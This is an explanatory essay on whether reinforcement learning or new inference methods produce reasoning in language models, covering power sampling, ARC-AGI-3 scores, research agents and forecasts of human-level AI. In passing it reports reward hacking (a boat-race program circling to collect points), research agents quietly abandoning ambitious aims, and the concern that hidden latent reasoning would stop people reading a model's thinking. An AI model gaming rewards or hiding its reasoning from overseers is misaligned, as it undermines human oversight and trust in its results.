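4. The model adds another block, and the process continues until the answer is complete.

If the rewrites came straight from the base model, the program would accept a rewrite *x′* of a text *x* with probability

min(1, [*p*(*x′*) / *p*(*x*)]*ᵅ*⁻¹).

The exponent is one less than *α* because the model already proposes probable rewrites more often. With *α* at 4, the value that worked best, the program would have a one-in-eight chance of accepting a rewrite half as probable as the old text. In practice, Karan and Du generate the rewrites at a low temperature and adjust the formula accordingly.

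They compared the results with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, after training on competition mathematics.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
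| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and sometimes beat it elsewhere. It also kept answers more varied, so it did better than reinforcement learning when a model was allowed several attempts at a problem. But low temperature alone provided most of the gain in mathematics, and some of the wins were over weak baselines. Reinforcement learning hardly helped Phi-3.5-mini in mathematics and made it worse at programming, which was not part of that training.

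For mathematics answers averaging 679 tokens, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows with answer length, because each rewrite has more text to replace. At the same settings, an answer of 6,500 tokens would take about 85 times as many. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that builds many candidate answers in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

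### A few decisive tokens

Power sampling did less well on a harder test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling did not consistently beat choosing the most likely token at each step. On the easier mathematics problems that Karan and Du had used, power sampling added 2 to 4 points for three base models, but reinforcement learning still led by about 10 points.

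The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a base model already running at a fairly low temperature, so the benefit of power sampling was bound to look smaller. They also seem to have used a stronger reinforcement-learning recipe.

One would also expect sharpening to fail on hard problems. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, raising probabilities to a power favours it even more, much as a majority vote would. Sharpening can favour repetitive text too, because each repetition is easy to predict and therefore probable. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

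Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain from reinforcement learning. At each token, they compared the next token that the base model ranked most likely with the one that the trained model ranked most likely. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and had the base model generate the rest. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

| How the answer was written | Solved in one try |
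|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

One opening word provided about a third of the gain, probably because it starts the kind of text in which someone works through a problem carefully. The other borrowed tokens mattered more. Together they almost doubled the average answer length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, although the base model still wrote nearly all of the text.

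Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling similarly departs from the base model mainly at a few decision points where the next token is uncertain. Both methods may therefore work by changing a few important choices, but on the AIME only the trained model made the right ones often enough. This supports the middle claim for hard problems, since the base model could carry out most of a solution but needed a trained model to choose the direction at key points.

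### A thousand examples

However, training may not need to be extensive. In early 2025, researchers collected 1,000 hard questions with chains of thought from one of Google's reasoning models. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Finetuning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%, and on a broader set of mathematics problems from 84.0% to 92.6%. Yang (2026) reports in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that about half of the answers in the training set were wrong, so the finetuned model, s1, must have learned more about how to work on a problem than about mathematics.

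The researchers could also control how long s1 reasoned, with a method called budget forcing. If the model starts to end its chain of thought too early, a program blocks the ending and adds a word such as "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. If the model takes too long, the program makes it answer. Yang reports that this crude method lets s1 benefit from extra computation at answer time. That benefit may depend on the earlier finetuning, because Zhang and colleagues found that inserting words like "Wait" into a base model's answers by fixed rules did not reproduce the gains from a trained model's choices.

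Yang concludes that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained network and that pretraining sets the true ceiling. The first claim is plausible, since 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics. But the chains of thought came from a stronger model, and the starting model had already had some training after pretraining. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples from R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, so later training could still add a lot. Drawing out one ability with a few examples also doesn't show that pretraining sets the ceiling, because longer training might still create other abilities. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go with no pretraining.

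### Reward from the start

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite lesson from Go. They argue that learning to predict human text may leave a model with poor reasoning habits that later reinforcement learning can't undo. A model can often predict the next token from superficial patterns without learning the method that produced the text. They would rather train models on reward from the start.

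To test this, Han and colleagues trained programs to play Go on a 9×9 board. One learned only from rewards. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 human players, then learned from rewards with a penalty for straying too far from what they had imitated. Companies often use a similar penalty to stop language models from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. The program that learned only from rewards won 66% of its games against a program trained with a mild penalty and 92% against one trained with a strong penalty. But Han and colleagues accept that the two methods might end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the penalty may have held the programs back more than the imitation did. The penalty can't be the whole explanation for language models, though, because Yue and colleagues left it out of the run in the table and the trained model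 still fell behind at 256 tries.

Han and colleagues couldn't train a language model from scratch in this way, so they tested a small pretrained one on multiple-choice questions about perpendicular vectors. With reinforcement learning alone, it got 93% of new questions right. When it learned to copy correct answers without any working before reinforcement learning, it got only 80%, because it stopped reasoning step by step. This is a good argument against training on bare answers, but it is weak evidence against ordinary pretraining, because both versions started from a pretrained model.

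They also asked models to write simple programs in obscure programming languages and gave the rules in the prompt. In one language, GPT-4o never wrote a working program to copy a five-character input, while o1 succeeded 95% of the time. But o1 almost never wrote one that could sort five numbers. Reasoning helped a lot with an unfamiliar language, but the models of that time still couldn't do everything in it that they could do in Python.

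The main obstacle to Han and colleagues' proposal is that an untrained network would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a network writing at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. They suggest starting with games and artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens, then moving to language, but they acknowledge that the skills might not transfer.

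### Having an ability and being able to use it

Even if pretraining supplied all the knowledge, a model might still need something else to use it. The base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 69% of the olympiad-level problems within 256 tries but only 10% in one. For someone who can't check 256 answers, whether the model can do olympiad mathematics depends on the inference procedure. Training the model to reason raised its single-try score to 28%, still less than half of what the base model solved in 256 tries.

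Power sampling and reinforcement learning are partly two ways of getting the same improvement. Karan and Du found that, in mathematics, the trained model's answers were mostly among those already most probable under the base model. To that extent, reinforcement learning is a form of amortised inference, in which computation done during training replaces computation repeated for each question. By their estimate, power sampling on a set of questions takes about as much computation as one round of training on a set of the same size. A company answering millions of questions would therefore use less computation by training once.

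This undermines the middle claim on easier problems, where a good sampler can replace much of the training. The weak claim still holds, because the sampler uses several times as much computation for each answer. On harder problems, training still does something that no known sampler can. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found holds for short training runs on small models, but the Manufactoria experiment shows that reinforcement learning can sometimes exceed it. Leading companies train much larger models for much longer, and outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on those models without access to the base models.

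## Where does reasoning in text fall short, and would another kind of inference do better?

Supporters of the strong claim think written reasoning will fall short of human-level intelligence however well developers train it. In early 2026, some of their best evidence was a set of games that people, but not models, could learn without instructions. Leading models have since mastered those games. They still do badly at original research, but this may be due more to how they learn, or to how little feedback research gives them, than to reasoning in text.

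### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3*, from March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games that its designers invented for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished on their first attempt.

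A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a fairly good human player who is also new to the game. Each level scores

(human moves / model's moves)²,

and later levels count for more. Suppose a model finishes the first three of five levels and takes twice as many moves as the human on each. Each of those levels scores 25%. The five levels have weights from 1 to 5, so the game scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15, or 10%. A model that finished all five levels at that pace would still score only 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%.

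| Model | Date (2026) | Keeps only its notes between moves | Keeps its reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

(The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.)

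Much of the early failure came from a lack of memory. The standard test deletes a model's chain of thought after every move and keeps only its replies, which can include notes. Losing every train of thought would make a person do badly too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones in the table. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, and summarise it when it grew too long, the same model scored 38.3%. François Chollet accepts settings like these if they are available to every user and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

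GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Supporters of the strong claim had said that language models lacked such a world model. Thinking longer about each move made the run cheaper, because the model made fewer moves. With notes only, it scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. People are still much cheaper: the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 or less per attempt.

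For a short time, a different inference procedure did much better than free-form reasoning. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues put unchanged language models inside a program called Schema (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The model identifies the objects in a game's grid and writes a second program that predicts what each move will do. Schema checks those predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model corrects its program when they fail. The model then uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, although the researchers reran its weakest games at a higher setting and kept the better score.

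Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on the harder private games without Schema. Writing down explicit rules and testing them clearly worked better than what earlier models had done. But a model could learn to do this in its own chain of thought, so the early failures did not show a limit on reasoning in text.

Some of the improvement may come from practice, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public and could have trained it on similar ones. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. That would be a weakness in what the model had learned, which a longer search through the same ideas might not fix.

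### Research without an answer key

Unlike games, research rarely provides a clear signal of success. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that they had never seen. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

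The agents could try out a method and measure the gain, so a missing verifier doesn't fully explain this result. But each trial was slow and expensive, so they needed good judgement about which ideas to try. The comparison is also harsh, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked, and most human researchers who set out to improve training in the same week would not have found it either. So the score of 15% doesn't measure how far the agents are from a typical researcher.

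AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a second experiment, in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had reviewed their own drafts and found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but they responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for running models unspent.

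Here the fault does look like one of inference, since the agents had time, money and useful criticism and used all three poorly. But it isn't clear that reasoning in text caused it. A model that has practised mostly on tasks lasting hours may never have learned when to abandon several days of work, and training on longer tasks might teach it this. Agents are also getting better at shorter research tasks while still reasoning in text. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, their success rate on the company's research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight.

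Judging research is harder still. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one experts prefer. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang ran three newer models on the test. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

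With so few pairs, a model that guessed would have roughly a one in 25 chance of scoring about 60% or more, and a larger sample might not confirm the apparent decline. But the newer models did not show the large improvement they have shown in mathematics. The most likely reason is a lack of feedback in training. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts in a day, while a research proposal may take a year to succeed or fail, and experts often disagree about the result. Another inference procedure would have the same problem, because it also has to pick the best of its candidate answers. If its judge is right 60% of the time, it will choose the better of two drafts only a little more often than chance.

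*ARC-AGI-3* argues more generally that reasoning models work well when the base model knows the subject and a program can check answers exactly, and that human reasoning does not depend on either condition in the same way. This would also explain why models can solve open problems in mathematics but still fall short at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

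### Planning by optimisation

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that a machine should plan with a learned world model instead of reasoning in text. He left Meta in 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how such a system would work. In outline, the process has four steps.

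1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns what the system observes into an abstract description *s*, a list of numbers that leaves out most of the detail.
2. A predictor takes the description and an imagined action *a* and predicts the next description. The system repeats this for each action in a plan.
3. A cost function measures how far the last predicted description is from the goal.
4. An optimiser changes the imagined actions until the cost stops falling. Only then does the system act.

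In symbols, the system looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *aₜ* that minimise *C*(*sₜ*), where each description comes from the one before it.

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 30 cm in two pushes, and its world model predicts that a push of force *F* moves the cup 2*F* cm. The robot first simulates two pushes of force 5, which would move the cup 20 cm. The cost is the square of the remaining distance, so it is 100. More force would lower the cost, so the optimiser raises both pushes to 7.5, which brings the predicted cost to zero before the robot has touched the cup. To move the cup somewhere else, the robot can make a new plan without further training. Lake and colleagues found that programs that played Frostbite lacked this flexibility.

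LeCun bases his case for abstract descriptions on video. A language model can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but a video model can't do this for every possible frame. Even the small grids of ARC-AGI-3 could show about 10⁴⁹³² different pictures, and a video frame could show far more. Some researchers cut video into pieces and predict them one at a time, as they do with text. LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because much of a future frame depends on things that the earlier frames don't show. Similarly, physicists can predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume, even though they can't predict where each molecule will go.

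The easiest way to make descriptions predictable is for the encoder to give every image the same one. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training.

In the best-known result, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. So far, such systems manage only fairly short and specific tasks, perhaps partly because errors accumulate over a long plan, as they do in a chain of thought. LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels ignore more detail and predict further ahead, but he leaves open how a system would choose the right level for a problem.

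The cost function is a second weak point. Writing one for a cup is easy, but one for a business plan or a research project would need the same judgement that language models lack when they compare research proposals.

LeCun also objects that a pure language model does no search. He accepts that a system does a form of search if it writes many chains of thought and another network picks the best, but he doesn't count such a system as a pure language model. So part of his disagreement with the companies that build reasoning models is about what to call those models.

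### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Bengio favours generative flow networks, which should keep more of the unusual solutions that Yue and colleagues saw models lose in reinforcement learning. A generative flow network learns to produce each answer *x* with probability

*R*(*x*) / Σ *R*(*x′*),

where *R* is the reward and the sum runs over all possible answers.

Training treats reward like water that flows from an empty answer, through partial answers, to complete ones. The flow that reaches each complete answer must equal its reward, and the flow into each partial answer must equal the flow out of it. Suppose there are three complete answers, with rewards of 8, 4 and 4. Step A leads only to the answer worth 8, and step B leads to the two worth 4 each. If these are the only possible first steps, a flow of 8 goes through each, so the network should choose each of them half the time. A system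 that maximised reward would always choose A, which would be a mistake if the reward were only an estimate and one of the other answers were really better.

A generative flow network is an amortised version of Markov chain Monte Carlo. If the reward were the base model's probability of the whole answer, raised to a power, a perfectly trained flow network would do power sampling without having to rewrite its answers.

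In 2023, Hu, Bengio and others trained a language model in this way to write useful chains of thought. It learned small arithmetic problems from a few dozen examples better than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most other successes are in narrower tasks, such as proposing molecules. The network has to find some reward before it can learn where the reward is, so it has the same trouble as other methods when good answers are extremely rare or nobody can score them. No leading general-purpose model is known to rely on this kind of training. The method is at least as much a different way to train a reasoning model as a replacement for one, since the network can write its reasoning in text.

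### Small models made to order

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who worked on BPL, the program that learned handwritten characters, would use a language model only to set up the problem. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), the model translates a question into a probabilistic program, which describes what might be true and how likely it is. Standard inference software then works out the answer.

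In one of his team's tests, a person reads that Val and Gale lost a race to Sam and Kay, then judges how strong Sam is. The language model turns the result into a line of code, generates general facts about races in ordinary language (such as that effort matters as well as strength), and writes a small program that connects them.

A simplified version shows why the program helps. Suppose Sam races alone and is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong player beats a typical opponent 80% of the time, and a weak player does so 20% of the time. If Sam wins, the probability that Sam is strong rises to 80%. Then we learn that the opponent had a stomach virus. The language model adds illness to the program, so that a strong player wins 95% of the time and a weak one 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Sam is strong falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or 61%. A language model that reasons in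 words may take the virus into account but get the size of the change wrong.

When other participants made up surprises like this one, the system's judgements were much closer to people's than those of a language model alone. In another experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. The researchers translated the descriptions into code for a physics simulation. The average result of a few simulations predicted people's answers well, even with small language models.

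These tests measure agreement with people rather than correctness, and they cover a few simple subjects. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and says that scientists have written at least part of the world model in every subject where the predictions are good. He hopes that language models will learn to write all of it. As evidence that language models need the help, he points out that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME in December 2025 but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

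The results on ARC-AGI-3 support Tenenbaum's idea more strongly than his own experiments do. In Schema, as in his proposal, a language model writes a small program for the situation at hand and leaves much of the inference to that program. But GPT-6 Astra's notation suggests that a language model can also build a model of the situation within its reasoning, and many language models can already write and run code. Language models and Tenenbaum's alternative are therefore becoming harder to tell apart.

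Other researchers give symbols a larger role. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combining it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24% raised the score to about 32%, but by then Opus 5 was scoring about 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Searching for rules works well when a few built-in operations can describe every puzzle, but nobody has a similar set of operations for medicine or law.

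Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs combines language models with symbolic procedures, goes further. He told Transformer that a language model can't produce truly new ideas alone because its parameters are fixed, and compared it to a net that still has holes however densely it is woven. The company's example of a new idea is a strong, light, flexible sheet with overlapping scales like those of a butterfly's wing. But the journalist and her editor each gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got similar designs. The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with Cao's view, unless every proof counts as a recombination of old ideas, in which case most human mathematics would too.

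### Reasoning without words

Written reasoning has a bottleneck, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore let a model reason in that internal state.

One method takes the list of numbers that the network computes at the end of a pass and feeds it back as the next input, without choosing a word. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a version of GPT-2 to do this. The method did worse than a written chain of thought on school arithmetic but better on a logic puzzle that required searching through a web of facts, perhaps because the numbers can represent several possible next steps at once.

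A looped network runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps without more parameters. This kind of network can find long routes in few rounds. In 2025, a looped network with 7 million parameters scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than many language models thousands of times its size. Its developers had trained it for these puzzles, so it could do little else.

Energy-based reasoning works more like LeCun's planner. A network learns to give each pair of question and answer a number, called its energy, which is low when the two fit together. To answer a question, a program starts with a rough answer and repeatedly changes it to lower the energy, stopping when further changes no longer help. Harder questions can take more steps, and the final energy gives some idea of how good the answer is. Training the network is difficult because, as LeCun explains, energy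 has to be low near real examples and higher everywhere else, and there are far more wrong answers than a training program can show it. If the network gives a low energy to a wrong answer it has never seen, the search may well end up with that answer.

All three methods make training slower or less stable. A hidden step can't begin until the previous one has finished, so training loses much of a transformer's parallelism. The model also has no human text of hidden reasoning to imitate, so it must discover useful steps from the final answers. If the methods did work at scale, people could no longer read how a model reached its answer, which is already a concern with stronger base models.

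The complexity theorems don't settle whether hidden reasoning is worth pursuing, because a long enough chain of thought can imitate a looped network too. It could take far less compute, but so far it has shown an advantage only in small models, on tasks that suit them.

### A gap in learning

Other critics think inference is the wrong place to look. In 2025, Sutskever said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Most people would expect a second student, who does nearly as well after 100 hours, to have the better career.

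Driving shows how much less practice people can need than software. A new driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Transformer, Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison leaves out the years people spend learning to see and move before their first driving lesson. Those years probably don't account for all of the difference, though, and letting the software deliberate for longer at each junction would not reduce the number of miles it needed.

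The second part of this diagnosis is the lack of continual learning. People keep getting better at a new job for years, but a language model's parameters stay the same after training, so it starts every new conversation with the same abilities. It can keep notes, but notes are a poor substitute for practice, just as reading even very good notes on someone else's violin lessons wouldn't teach a person to play.

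This diagnosis fits the failures in research fairly well. Scientists learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing partly by seeing ideas succeed and fail over years. The agents in Epoch AI's test had only what they had learned in training and what they found out during the test.

However, learning and inference overlap more than the diagnosis suggests. Learning from a few examples means working out which rules probably produced them, which statisticians call inference. BPL learned a new letter from one drawing by searching for a program that could have produced it. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of each new game in fewer moves than most people, without any change to its parameters. So an inference procedure can learn some things from a few examples, at least when a short set of rules explains what the system sees. It is less clear that it can acquire skills that are hard to put into words,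 or learn from months of experience that won't fit into a model's context.

Another option is to adjust a network's parameters while it works. The system that won the 2025 ARC contest did this for each puzzle. ARC Prize also describes CompressARC, a small network with no pretraining that learns each puzzle from the puzzle alone. It solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that people and large models both depend heavily on what they learned earlier. A company that continually adjusts a model also has to prevent new learning from damaging old abilities, and test a model that keeps changing.

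David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, thinks AI systems should get their intelligence from experience. In April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose systems would learn by trial and error instead of imitating human data. AlphaZero is his best evidence, because it learned chess this way and beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program. But it needed exact rules and a clear winner. Outside such games, a system can learn to collect the reward in a way nobody intended. In one early OpenAI experiment, a program that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles to collect points. It is also unclear how a system with no human data would find its first correct proof or useful paragraph, which was the main obstacle for Han and colleagues too.

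### What language models learn about the world

None of these alternatives has matched scaled language models on a wide range of tasks. Flow networks, looped networks and probabilistic programs have done best on small problems that their designers chose. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, compared today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2.

This is good evidence about what works now but weaker evidence about which idea is best. Companies have spent hundreds of times more on language models than on any alternative. Before the transformer, a similar comparison would have favoured other methods. The text that language models need was also already on the internet, whereas developers of world models want first-person videos of ordinary tasks, and some are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

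More importantly, language models are improving where the critics expected them to be weakest. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The newer model beat most of the systems built specifically for robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Controlling a simulated robot is still much easier than working in a real kitchen, but LeCun thought this kind of task would require a separate world model.

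A language model may instead form its own world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a board game, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the network represented the board in its internal activity and used this representation to choose moves. Keeping track of the board is the easiest way to predict which moves are legal, so training the network to predict moves produced something like a map of the game.

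A later study is less encouraging. Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York until the networks gave nearly perfect routes. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained impossible streets and connections. Because the map was poor, closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from almost 100% to 67%.

Training rewarded these networks only for plausible directions, and an inaccurate internal map was good enough for ordinary trips. They also had to answer without reasoning. A modern agent could look at a real map, notice that its route was blocked and try another, so the result is better evidence of what prediction alone teaches a network than of what a whole system can do. But many subjects have no such map, and the agent would have to rely on whatever model of the world it had learned.

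## How has the dispute changed forecasts of human-level AI?

Anyone who forecasts when human-level AI will arrive has to assume something about this dispute. If scaling current methods is enough, the date depends on how quickly companies can add chips, data and money. If AI also needs an undiscovered way of inferring or learning, the forecast has to include the time it will take to discover one, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

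### A forecast with two scenarios

Suppose a forecaster considers two scenarios at the end of 2026. In the first, human-level AI takes 1,000 times as much effective computation as the best models at that time used in training. (An algorithm that halves the computation needed to train a model counts as doubling effective computation.) If effective computation grows tenfold a year, human-level AI arrives at the end of 2029.

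In the second scenario, AI also needs a missing idea. Researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year, and then take two years to build a system around it. If *p* is the probability of the first scenario, the chance of having human-level AI after *t* years is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.9*ᵗ*⁻²),

from the third year on.

| Chance that scaling is enough | Human-level AI by the end of 2029 | By the end of 2036 | Year in which the chance passes 90% |
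|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 91% | 2035 |
| 50% | 55% | 78% | 2044 |
| 20% | 28% | 66% | 2048 |

The chance for 2029 depends almost entirely on whether the forecaster thinks scaling is enough. The later dates also depend heavily on how quickly researchers find the idea. If their yearly chance of finding it were 30% instead of 10%, the middle row would pass 90% in 2033 rather than 2044. That yearly chance is the number with the least evidence behind it.

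### What earlier forecasters assumed

The best-known forecast based on computation is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra defined a transformative model as one with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much. She based her estimates of the computation on comparisons with biology. The lowest, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest, about 10⁴¹, was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. For others, she assumed a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain and estimated how much training it would need.

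Cotra weighted the estimates and got a median date of about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. To allow for missing algorithms, she assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two or three years, and she set aside 10% of the probability for requirements that none of the estimates covered. A steady halving is a reasonable model of many small improvements but a poor model of one essential idea, which may arrive next year or in 30 years.

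In the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added up expected growth in computation and improvements in algorithms, then allowed separately for "unhobbling", which meant letting trained models reason at length, use tools and work on longer tasks. At the time, models could make good use of only hundreds of tokens per problem. Aschenbrenner suggested that using millions might help as much as increasing pretraining about 1,000-fold, based on how search trades off against training in board games. He called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". On this view, models still lacked a better inference procedure in 2024, but a fairly small amount of further training might supply it.

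In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research, which reported in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics.

The result shows that confidence in scaling was far from universal, but the question's wording makes the result hard to use in a forecast. OpenAI's o1 had been out for six months by then, so respondents may have differed on whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought counted as a current approach. They also weren't asked how long it would take to find whatever was missing, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect human-level AI within five years.

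### Anthropic's doubled pace

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. According to quotations in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

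METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. That spring, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos. METR's finding counts against this as an explanation for the whole trend. METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in research, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. This guess is much less certain than the finding about computation. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

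Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

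Computation still matters, because METR ruled it out only as the cause of the acceleration. Suppose training computation grows fourfold a year, better algorithms triple its effect each year, and abilities grow with the logarithm of this effective computation. Effective computation then grows 12-fold a year, and it would have to grow 144-fold a year to double the pace of progress. If training computation still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to supply a factor of 36 instead of three.

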